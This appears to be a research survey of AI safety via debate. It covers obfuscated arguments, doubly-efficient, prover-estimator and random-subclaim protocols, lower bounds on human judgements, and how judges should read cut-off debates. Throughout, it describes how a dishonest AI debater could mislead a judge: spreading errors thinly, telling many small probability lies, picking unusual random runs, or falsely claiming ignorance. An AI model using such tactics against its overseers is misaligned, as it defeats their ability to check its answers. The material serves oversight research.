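One commenter suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands. During the debate, each could quote a passage from the other's text and demand the sentences that support it. One of the researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they would probably run debates in practice. But it restricts debate to questions where the debaters have time to write down and check the whole argument.

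That restriction can be severe if an AI system uses shortcuts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a system that solves a problem in steps people can't judge, though the debaters can break each one down into simpler steps that people can judge. Suppose the system takes 1,000 steps, and each breaks down into 1,000 simpler ones. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob could identify one bad step at the higher level, Alice would need to write out only that step in detail, for a total of about 2,000 steps. An obfuscated argument prevents this reduction because Bob doesn't know which step to pick. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes software. The system would have to document every piece of its code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

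Another option is to reward Bob for saying how likely each step is to be false. This fails if the judge only declares a winner, because Alice's claim that a step is certain beats Bob's estimate of 99.9% in 999 cases out of 1,000. Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring so that debaters lose far more for being confidently wrong than they gain for being slightly overconfident and right. On average the rule favours accurate probabilities, but it needs a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly rejects one true step in 1,000, ten checks will turn up a rejected step in about 1% of honest arguments and 2% of arguments like Alice's, which is a weak signal for training.

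A different commenter proposed letting Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. This could work for RSA-2048, where he can explain why factoring is hard, but not for questions where his suspicion rests on experience he can't put into words. Barnes and Christiano considered a related idea, restricting debate to kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, but they hadn't identified any such kinds.

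*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to test whether Alice could really know what she claims. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy says there are none in a range where Bob put one, he can prove it wrong. For this to work, Bob must be able to create questions whose answers he knows and which Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. For some problems, such as the hash puzzles in proof-of-work systems, creating a solved example is too hard. A commenter pointed out that the copy could also say "I don't know." To hold this against Alice, the judge would need to know that Bob's question was about as hard as the original, and the researchers had no useful way to define similar difficulty.

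Christiano and Barnes also considered alternatives to debate. A model may trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training, without remembering how it performed on each example. Two debaters could then argue endlessly about how well the rule had worked, with no way to check. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* proposes searching for instructions that people find plausible and that help them label the training data correctly. If every husky in a set of photographs is on snow, a model might learn to recognise snow instead of huskies. People would prefer an instruction to look for a fluffy, wolf-like dog, and could use it to label new photographs. But instructions that capture everything a large model has learned might be far too long, or impossible to put into words. The paper describes the scheme as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm."

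### What debaters of limited power could settle

It is uncertain how often debaters would run into the problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats the OpenAI work as a sign that obfuscation tends to emerge naturally. Barnes was more cautious and told Filan that the team had constructed several of these arguments and found them convincing, but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. The team also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

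In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suggested that Alice may be able to spread her error thinly enough only in special circumstances, which people could learn to recognise. The reply was that milder cases are probably common, for instance when Alice knows that more work would improve her answer. But Bob can win those if he has more time or computing power than Alice, so developers could check whether the result changes when they give one side more. Factoring is harder to deal with because the search yields nothing useful until it finds a factor.

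If debaters can't reliably find flaws in long arguments, debate loses most of its theoretical power. Barnes and Christiano put the limit for debaters with polynomial computing power at the class MA. This class is close to NP, so a debate could settle little beyond questions whose answers the judge could check directly.

For people, the limit would exclude much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could verify at every step. Debate might still help people check arguments too large to understand unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

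## The view that better rules can make debates settle in time

Obfuscated arguments work because the rules require Bob to name the false step. Since 2023, theorists at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have designed three protocols that avoid this problem. One makes Alice write out her whole argument, so that Bob can check every line. Another lets Bob spread his doubts over many subclaims. The most recent lets him pick a subclaim at random. Each protocol has a proof that the honest debater wins, but only for certain questions.

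The proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers a question in one step without revealing how. The debaters can predict its answers because they have learned a lot about what people think, but the judge has to ask real people.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE theorem gives the honest debater unlimited computing power, so it covers debates that Bob could win only by searching through every possible solution. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* excludes such debates. Suppose each step of a task consists of either applying a fixed rule or asking a person one question. The honest debater may do only a little more work than the task requires, but must beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

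One version uses the halving method from the prime-counting debate. Bob can find the wrong half by running each half himself from the starting point Alice gives. This takes T steps in the first round, and each later round takes half as many as the one before, for a total of about 2T. In another version, Alice writes out every step and Bob names one that is wrong. A third version handles tasks that involve chance.

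| Version | Rounds | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | log T | T log T | S log T | at most one |
| Alice writes out every step | 1 | T log T | L log T | at most one |
| Tasks involving chance | T | K² T log T | K² + L log T | K² |

S is the amount of memory the task uses, L is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how much small errors matter. The entries leave out constant factors, except for the single questions and the single round.

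If Alice has to find a solution as well as check it, she states the solution at the start, and the debate is about whether it passes the check. The honest debater must already have the solution, because the work in the table doesn't include finding it.

### Why chance defeats simple halving

People often disagree. For example, three-quarters of experts may say that a study has a clear methodological flaw, while the rest say it doesn't. A task that consults people is therefore random and can end differently each time it runs. The debate is then about how likely an answer is, for example whether the task gives the answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time.

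Halving depends on there being one correct midpoint, but a random simulation has many possible ones. Suppose the task is to toss a fair coin 100 times, and Alice claims that this usually produces at least 60 heads, when it does so only about 3% of the time. She describes a run with 30 heads after 50 tosses and 60 after 100. Bob tosses a coin 50 times and gets 24 heads, but this doesn't refute her, because 30 is also possible. Whichever half he disputes, they end up arguing about a single toss that Alice says landed heads, which is also possible. Alice can mislead the judge by choosing an unusual run, because every step in it could have happened.

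The protocol stops Alice from choosing by having the debaters produce the run together. They repeat these moves for each of the T steps:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes".
2. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. Neither copy knows the other's number.
3. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the step counts as "yes".
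4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her figure.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict. Suppose Alice says the probability of "yes" is 75%, and the debaters pick the numbers 0.62 and 0.81. These add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. Because 0.43 is below 0.75, the step counts as "yes". As long as one of the numbers is random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a dishonest debater can't control it. To get 60 heads reliably, Alice would have to lie about the probability of heads, and the judge can check that.

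Alice could still tell many small lies. Suppose a plan goes ahead only if it passes 1,000 checks, and it has a 99.9% chance of passing each one. Its chance of going ahead is then 37%. If Alice claims 99.97% for every check, the calculated chance rises to 74%, but the judge would need a huge number of answers to detect the difference on any single check. The theorem therefore limits how much such errors can add up. If every probability is wrong by at most some amount, the final probability may be wrong by at most K times that amount. In this example K is above 500. For any task of T steps, K is at most proportional to T, and the protocol saves human judgements only when K is well below the square root of T.

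Under these conditions, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would then be right about 98% of the time. The number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with T, but it can still be large. Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter proof might need far fewer.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice searches for studies, excludes those with clear flaws, and analyses the rest. She has to write down her reason for each decision, and Bob has to check them all. If he objects to one exclusion, people only have to assess that study.

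Writing everything down prevents obfuscation, but it gives up the savings from an AI system's shortcuts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that, on a widely held view of computation, spelling out those shortcuts in steps people can follow makes an argument only polynomially longer. But the result might still be as long as the model's training data.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to exploring one branch of an argument tree, but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits each claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then earns points by showing that his probabilities are too high or too low.

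The debaters agree in advance on how subclaims combine, for example that all of them must be true or that most must be. They also agree on a number, ρ (rho), that sets how fast the stakes rise. Alice starts by answering the question, and Bob says how likely a "yes" answer is to be right. Alice receives an opening reward, which is larger on average if Bob gives her answer a high probability. Each round then has five moves:

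1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides the score. On average, Alice gains the difference between his earlier figure for the claim and the figure his new probabilities imply. If she named the wrong direction, she loses that amount instead.
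5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, where the stakes are ρ times as high.

The game is zero-sum, and the number of rounds is the depth of the tree. At the end, a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the last subclaim, and a person judges it, so each debate needs one human judgement.

### One round with three subclaims

Suppose the question is whether a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. Alice correctly says yes, and gives three subclaims: the engineers' calculations allow it, a load test confirmed it, and sensors show no unusual strain. The debaters have agreed that the answer is yes if at least two of these are true. In fact all three are. Bob put the chance of a yes at 30%, and Alice has said that this is too low. With ρ set at 1.5, his main options are:

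| Bob's probabilities for the subclaims | Implied chance of "yes" | Alice gains now | Largest error on a subclaim | Alice gains next round if Bob then tells the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are certainly true | 100% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Each is 80% likely, independently | 90% | 0.60 | 20 points | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| A 30% chance that all are true, and a 70% chance that only one is | 30% | 0 | 47 points | 0.70 | 0.70 |

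In the last row, Bob avoids contradicting himself by giving each subclaim a 53% chance. Alice picks one and says 53% is too low. Eventually he has to admit the truth, or the human judge will reveal it. The higher stakes make up for the smaller error. Whatever he does, he loses at least 0.70 points because of his opening lie. The lie reduced Alice's opening reward by only 0.47, so he would have done better to tell the truth.

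Now suppose that the answer is yes only if all three subclaims are true, and that one is false but neither debater knows which. Alice still says yes. Bob says that her answer is certainly wrong and that each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one. Each therefore has a 67% chance of being true, which agrees with his opening figure, so Alice gains nothing in this round. In the next, she could say that 67% is too low for one of the subclaims. She would have a two-thirds chance of gaining a third of a point and a one-third chance of losing two-thirds of a point (before the higher stakes are applied), so her average gain would be zero. Saying "too high" would do no better.

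Bob has beaten a false argument without finding the false step, but this works only if he knows as much as Alice. If she knew which subclaim was false and Bob didn't, she could pick it, say that 67% was too high and gain from it. Irving stated this condition explicitly in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). He expects it to hold when the debaters are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not when Alice is much stronger.

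### What stability adds

Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument. If an honest argument has 1,000 steps that all have to be true, he can say that exactly one is false but he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, which is almost right, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. Alice can gain very little from such small errors.

Stability rules this out. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being misjudged, even if the mistakes tend to happen together. The bridge argument is stable with ρ = 1.5, because two of its three subclaims must be misjudged to overturn it. For an argument whose 1,000 steps all have to be true, ρ is 1,000.

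When an argument is stable, Bob can't reject its conclusion without being badly wrong about at least one subclaim, and Alice can direct the debate to that subclaim. Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument by spreading small doubts over all its subclaims, but he can't defeat an honest, stable argument this way. This means the scoring can count a vague suspicion against Alice without requiring Bob to say where the flaw is.

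The paper originally defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the earlier ones), which led to an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, as in the definition above.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

Under the theorem, if the tree has depth d, Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument is stable, then she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on average by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability, so the protocol doesn't reward false answers even when Alice has only unstable arguments, though it may then reject true ones.

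Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly in every Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays his best reply. The paper suggests imitating this in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The bound on Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because he has to give a probability for every combination. It contains a factor of q × 2³ᵠ, which is 1,536 for three subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. It also grows with ρ and depth, since Bob has to be accurate enough to detect a very small reward. At depth 10, this multiplies the bound by about 7,500 when ρ is 1.5 and about 18 trillion when ρ is 4. These are upper limits from a proof, so a real Bob might need to do much less work.

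The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him. It also doesn't give developers a way to build him, because it constructs his strategy by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice can tell them apart from the truth, which requires knowing the true answers.

### Picking a subclaim at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, replaces Bob's probabilities with a random choice. Alice answers the question, and each round then has four moves:

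1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must add up to the answer she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive that answer is to mistakes in the subclaims. If the result is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim.

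After d rounds, a person answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's. Each debate therefore uses one human judgement, as in prover-estimator debate.

A block is a set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were reversed. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity, which is what Bob calculates. In the bridge example, any two subclaims form a block, so Bob can give each subclaim a weight of one half, and the sensitivity is 1.5.

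If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly must form a block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their total weight is at least 1, and the sum of all the weights is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of her wrong answers. For the bridge, at least two of the three subclaims would have to be false, so this chance is at least two-thirds. After d rounds, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false answer that the human judge can identify.

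| How the subclaims combine | Alice's answers | Sensitivity | Debates needed to catch a lie at depth 5, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | All three true | 1.5 | about 8 |
| A majority of many studies | Two-thirds true | 4 | about 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 studies | 50 true | 50 | about 310 million |
| All of 99 | All true | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

The table gives the worst case, in which Alice has no more false answers than she needs. Sensitivity is the same quantity as stability in prover-estimator debate, so both protocols cover the same arguments. The number of debates needed to catch a lie depends on depth as well as sensitivity. At depth 10, catching a lie once takes about a million debates on average if the sensitivity is 4, and about 58 if it is 1.5. Each debate needs its own human judgement.

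Alice has to answer every subclaim in each round. Bob has to understand how the subclaims combine, but he doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. An honest Alice who answers everything correctly and stays within the limit never loses. If the developers repeat the debate many times, a single loss therefore shows that she made a mistake.

Bob can use the same method on any question and against any strategy Alice chooses, and repeating the debate brings his chance of catching a false answer as close to 1 as he likes. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters. Prover-estimator debate doesn't guarantee this.

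### Why no black-box protocol can do better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that, for a fixed argument tree, no protocol can succeed with substantially fewer uses of human judgement. To make the task as easy as possible, the proof lets Bob cooperate with the judge and shows them both the whole tree. Together they can ask the oracle m questions about the leaves, choosing each one based on earlier answers.

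Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point in the tree. However the questions are divided among the subclaims, some block gets at most 1/ρ of them. In the bridge example, there are always two subclaims that together get at most two-thirds of the questions. The same applies inside each of those subclaims, and so on down the tree. After d levels, some set of leaves gets at most 1/ρᵈ of the questions.

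If the human answers to exactly those leaves were different, the answer to the main question would change, but Bob and the judge would notice only if they had asked about one of those leaves. If they ask m questions, the chance of this is at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 90% of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions.

The new limit applies to the combined work of Bob and the judge, because it also counts the times Bob predicts what a person would say. It doesn't mean that people have to answer ρᵈ questions, so it is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human judgement when the answers don't vary. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob may have to predict the human answer at every leaf before he can show the judge the right leaf.

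The proof assumes that every leaf has a different question, and that Bob learns nothing about the others from the answer to one. Real debaters may know more. For example, an experienced programmer can often guess where a bug is without testing every line. The October protocol doesn't use this kind of knowledge, because Bob has to choose at random. The paper leaves open whether a better protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

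Another way past the limit would be to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Some of the strongest results about checking computations rely on reading the program being run, but nobody can read the program behind human judgement.

Stability also determines what a judge can check without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a single AI system that has to convince a judge. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work efficiently for every computation that relies on a black box, since one wrong answer from the black box may change the result and the judge would have to check every answer. But if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, the judge can check a sample. If that fraction is 5%, the judge has to check a modest multiple of 20 answers.

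When an argument is stable, a second debater still adds flexibility. The method of Chen and colleagues requires a full description of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can work out the tree as they go and only along the branch they follow.

### A question that none of the protocols covers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. By adding a few key phrases, he gave himself great power without the legislators noticing. Suppose an AI system drafts a law with 5,000 clauses. The law is safe, but people don't know that and want to find out whether any clause gives someone hidden powers.

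Checking each clause separately isn't enough, because two harmless clauses may be dangerous together. There are about 12.5 million pairs of clauses and 21 billion sets of three. The law is safe only if every combination is safe, so a single mistake would change the answer.

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to write an explanation for every combination, and Bob would have to check them all. In prover-estimator debate, Bob could spread tiny doubts over the combinations, and Alice would earn almost nothing for telling the truth. Under the October protocol, Bob could win by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Splitting the combinations into two groups in each round would reduce the sensitivity to 2. But even for pairs alone, this would take 24 rounds, and Bob would have about a one-in-17-million chance of reaching a single bad pair.

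If the law does contain a hidden power, Alice can easily defend that answer by pointing to the clauses that create it, and her argument has a sensitivity of 1. Stability therefore depends on which answer is right. Debate under these rules can confirm that a law has a loophole much more easily than it can confirm that the law has none, though people may often need assurance that there is none.

### How often real questions have stable arguments

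Nobody has measured whether most questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work doesn't settle it. They proved in 2025 that a stable version of an argument exists if the basic claims rest on enough independent pieces of evidence, but that proof used the earlier definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, a claim that needs all of 100 parts to be true still has a sensitivity of at least 100, however much evidence there is for each part. People would also have to judge whether the pieces of evidence are independent, which may be difficult. For example, ten studies could all be wrong because they use the same flawed data.

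Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on every human answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. In the example of the law, this would reduce mistakes about individual clauses, but one bad clause would still make the law unsafe.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* expresses the hope that questions fall into two groups. Some, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct, depend on every step, and debaters could write those steps in a form a computer can check. Others, such as most scientific questions, rest on a lot of imperfect evidence and would suit debate. The law doesn't fit either group, because its safety depends on every clause and a computer can't check what people would consider an abuse of power.

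In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's work, Barnes praised the theory but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol excludes any argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step. Barnes found it easy to think of things a model might know without having a short, stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language it has learned without seeing any translations. But such cases may be rare. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in the OpenAI physics experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

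Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, proposed a test of how often debaters can produce stable arguments. The debaters, but not the judge, would see a textbook proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses another particular theorem. Since a dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's approach is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

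## What a judge can conclude when a debate is cut off

The protocols in the previous section end on a subclaim that a person can answer. If a debate runs out of steps before reaching one, the judge has an answer that nobody has refuted yet. In July 2020, Abram Demski asked what a judge should conclude from such an answer.

### A debate over the sum of a list

Demski imagined a judge who can add two numbers but no more, and who wants AI systems to add long lists. In theory, the debaters should keep splitting the list in half, as in the prime-counting debate, until they disagree about the sum of two numbers. Demski doubted that they had any reason to do so.

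In his example, a debater loses by being the first to say something the judge can recognise as false. If neither does, the judge picks the more likely answer. The first debater gives the total as 92. The second asks for evidence, and the first replies that it has no incentive to offer any. The second then claims that the total is 91, with 50 from the first half of the list and 41 from the second. The first calls this a lie but won't say which figure is wrong. It says the judge already trusts it, because whoever answers first can pick the true answer and leave the opponent to defend a false one. It adds that breaking the total down would only give the opponent something to attack. The second debater can't win on the evidence, because the debate is too short for anyone to add up the whole list. The judge rules for 92 without learning which total is right.

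Demski argued that a judge who picks the more likely answer gives poor feedback throughout training. Early on, both debaters make many mistakes, so the judge has no reason to believe their subtotals. The judge also learns little about which total is right by catching one debater in a lie. Later, a judge who expects the first debater to be truthful will discount anything the second says. Demski also considered having the judge accept every statement that nobody refutes, as in school debating, but this rewards whoever speaks last.

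### Christiano's rule

Christiano replied the next day with a rule that depends on how many steps remain:

- With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- With N + 1 steps left and no challenge, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended each of their statements in a debate of length N.
- If a debater does challenge a statement with N + 1 steps left, the two hold a debate of length N about that statement alone, and its winner wins the whole debate.

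The third part comes from the OpenAI rules of late 2019. Christiano said a newer version would return to the original question afterwards, so that a debater who had made an untenable claim there would also be penalized for it.

Under this rule, the first debater can't win by refusing to explain its total. Christiano expected a debater who gives reasons to beat one who gives none and doesn't challenge the opponent's. The first debater must therefore dispute either the 50 or the 41, and the debate moves to that half of the list.

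The rule is meant to work by induction. With no steps left, the judge can check the sum of two numbers. With one step left, a debater can split four numbers into two pairs and give a subtotal for each. The debater would lose if the opponent challenged a false subtotal, so if the opponent challenges neither, the judge can accept both and add them. The same reasoning extends from four numbers to eight, and every further step doubles the length of the list. With ten steps, the judge can rely on an unchallenged total for 2,048 numbers.

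If the list has 4,096 numbers and the limit is still ten steps, the debaters halve it ten times and end up disputing the sum of four numbers, which the judge can't add. Both totals have survived a debate of length ten, and the judge has learned almost nothing about which is right, although one more step would have settled it.

### Why the strength of the inference is an open question

Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption is false at the start of training. He wrote that even at the end, an absence of challenges shows only that neither debater expects to win a debate of length N by a significant margin. For sums, this is strong evidence that the answer is correct, because a debater who knows the correct subtotals would be certain to win by challenging an error. It is weak evidence if the opponent suspects a mistake but can't find it, as with obfuscated arguments.

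The judge may also face two different answers that are both defensible at length N. Christiano called it an open question what the judge can infer from this, and considered it very similar to asking when iterated amplification gives good answers. He hoped that longer debates would support stronger inferences, but the example of 4,096 numbers suggests that the improvement may not be gradual. In that example, the judge can only guess after ten steps but can decide after 11, so an answer's survival in a long debate is weak evidence unless the judge has some idea of how long a debate the question needs.

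Christiano thought that if debaters give conflicting answers and agree that they can't resolve the conflict in the time left, how much a judge can infer from this should depend on how much time that is. If no time is left, the judge can't conclude anything from the fact that both answers survived.

Demski also asked whether a judge following the rule would be giving an honest opinion. Christiano said the judge's verdict would eventually come close to one. If debate works, the better answer wins at equilibrium, so a judge who believes that debate works will honestly believe the winning answer. He added that this is a consequence of debate working and not part of the argument that it works.

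### What the OpenAI judges assumed

Barnes and colleagues turned a similar idea into instructions for people. If the debaters have conceded every objection while rounds remain, the judge should assume that debating a conceded objection would more likely than not have led the judge to accept it. The judge should also assume that no other claim is open to an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted. If no rounds remain, the judge makes neither assumption.

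The same transcript can therefore justify different conclusions, depending on how many rounds remain. Suppose Bob has not objected to Alice's last argument. If three rounds remain, he chose not to continue, which suggests he expected to lose. If none remain, he may have had a good reply but no chance to give it.

The instructions also told the judge that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful, which was true in these experiments because the researchers had assigned the roles. In training, both debaters may be wrong, and then an unchallenged claim may be a mistake they share. The rules also treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues already recognised this weakness, which debaters exploit when they make obfuscated arguments.

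Christiano didn't think the lack of a more precise rule was the main obstacle to the experiments. In practice, the team just told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. When one debater gave arguments whose opposites would sound equally reasonable, and the other gave arguments simple enough to establish in the remaining depth, the second debater was more helpful and usually won.

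### Trusting whoever answered first

The first debater in Demski's example wins because the judge knows who answered first. Participants in the discussion suggested several ways to remove this advantage, but each has a drawback.

Both debaters could answer at the same time, but copies of one model may give the same answer, leaving the judge nothing to decide. Rohin Shah suggested sampling new answers until they differ, or rewarding variety early in training and gradually withdrawing the reward. Demski replied that copies may agree long before their answers are any good, though he accepted that some version of this would probably work.

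The judge could instead see both answers without knowing which came first. Demski worried that the debaters would argue about the order too. One might claim that the other's answer looks like a slight alteration of its own, or even point to activity in the other's neural network as proof.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, preferred yes-or-no questions with one debater assigned to each side, so that the judge has no reason to trust either side in advance. But the best answer to many questions is "it depends" or "both are wrong", and Demski relayed a concern that such debates would turn into arguments about what the question means.

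He also described a proposal by Scott Garrabrant in which the debaters defend unrelated claims and the judge decides who did better. The judge then doesn't need to determine whether two answers really conflict. Kosoy doubted that the proposal would keep judges alert. As the debaters improve, a judge may get used to hearing good answers and stop examining the arguments, even if the rules treat both sides alike. Neither the opponent nor the judge would then examine unchallenged statements.

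### Answers that survive to a given depth

The OpenAI researchers aimed to show that trained debaters give answers that are acceptable at depth D, meaning the judge wouldn't prefer any other answer after D steps of debate. Demski objected that a false answer could pass this test at every depth if its supporting argument never reached a leaf.

Barnes replied that this is a problem only when no answer has an argument tree that ends in fewer than D steps. An answer with such a tree beats any answer that needs a deeper one, because its defender can follow every challenge down to a claim the judge can check, while the rival's argument still rests on unproved claims when time runs out.

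Suppose a debate has 12 rounds, each of which halves the disputed range, and the question is how many primes there are up to 1,024. The correct count, 172, can be defended in ten rounds, so it beats 173 however elaborate the argument for 173 is. If the question is about primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, 12 rounds are too few to settle any exact count. The disputed range still contains 2⁸⁸ numbers at the end, and a debater who knows the true count has no advantage over one who made up a figure.

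Barnes accepted that the rules don't reward debaters for being honest about something they know if they have no argument for it that a person can follow to the end in fewer than D steps. Shah's proof avoids this gap by letting the debate continue for as long as the tree requires. In a debate with a limit, a debater's best remaining option may be to show that the question is too deep.

### Showing that a question is too deep

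Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can successfully argue that ignorance is justified. Without this condition, a debater could avoid answering any question by saying that nobody knows.

Two small game trees illustrate the idea. One player, Max, tries to make the final number as high as possible, and the other, Min, tries to make it as low as possible. The value of the game is the number they reach if both play perfectly. The debaters argue about whether this value is at most 4. Some paths through each tree are three moves long, but the debaters can play only two moves.

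| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Do the three-move paths affect the value? | No | Yes, the value is 5 |
| What Min can do within two moves | End the game at 4 or 2 | End it at 10, or leave Max with another move to make |
| What the debate establishes | The value is at most 4 | Two moves can't settle the question |

In the first tree, Max can't show that the question is too deep, because Min can end the game at a low enough number before the third move. In the second, Max moves toward the longer path. Min can avoid it only by accepting 10, which doesn't help prove that the value is at most 4. If Min doesn't avoid it, the debate stops before Max can make the third move, so there is no final number. Max has then justified the claim of ignorance, even though the third move would have shown that the value is 5.

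The same reasoning applies to a larger example, in which the debaters disagree about who would win a game that can last any number of moves, but their debate can last only 100. Alice says the game will take too long to resolve. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her defeat. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate was long enough. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer games.

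To make her case, Alice must show that a losing player can force a very long game, not just that such games exist. Irving and colleagues note that professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although Tromp and Farnebäck have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. The test also depends on how well Bob plays. If he could have won in 60 moves but misses the winning line, Alice will appear to have shown that the question is too deep.

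The same approach would help with counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. If Bob gives an exact count, Alice can reply that 12 rounds are too few to establish it and challenge him to try. After halving the range 12 times, he still has 2⁸⁸ numbers to account for, which supports her reply. The judge can therefore confirm her answer within the limit, but still doesn't know the count.

### When "we cannot know" becomes the best answer

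Outside games and arithmetic, the judge has to decide when a debater is justified in claiming that the answer can't be known. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues suggest that Bob should then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. A judge who regards almost any two advantages as impossible to compare will always let Alice win this way, while a judge who insists on a ranking will reject her claim even when she is right.

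Debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice this, since they can count how often debaters claim ignorance. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater gives a definite answer when it should have admitted ignorance and the opponent can't win by pointing this out. Irving and colleagues accept honest ignorance but consider the second failure much worse, because "successful lies could be disastrous."

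An honest debater who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument needs some credit for saying that the matter is unresolved. But the same credit gives a dishonest debater who is losing a reason to say the same thing.

### Fixed and random endings

Demski questioned whether debaters should know how many steps they have. On the last turn, a debater could claim anything because its opponent couldn't reply. On the turn before, it could make claims that take more than one step to refute, and so on back through the debate. He proposed ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every step. The expected number of remaining steps would then stay constant, so debaters would have to be equally ready to defend a claim whenever they made it.

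Christiano replied that the problem arises only if the judge believes last-minute claims. If a debater says "X, because Y and Z" with no steps left, the judge should accept this only if Y, Z and the inference are self-evident. Otherwise, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X", and a debater who overstates its case should lose to one who doesn't. The judge can apply this standard because they know how many steps remain.

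If a debate ends at random, a debater can't count on it ending before a late false claim is exposed, but an early false claim is no longer guaranteed to be exposed either. The table compares a debate with exactly 20 steps left to one with an average of 20 left, assuming that the opponent always follows the right branch.

| Steps needed to expose a false claim | Chance of exposing it with exactly 20 left | Chance of exposing it with 20 left on average |
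|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 61% |
| 20 | 100% | 38% |
| 40 | 0% | 14% |

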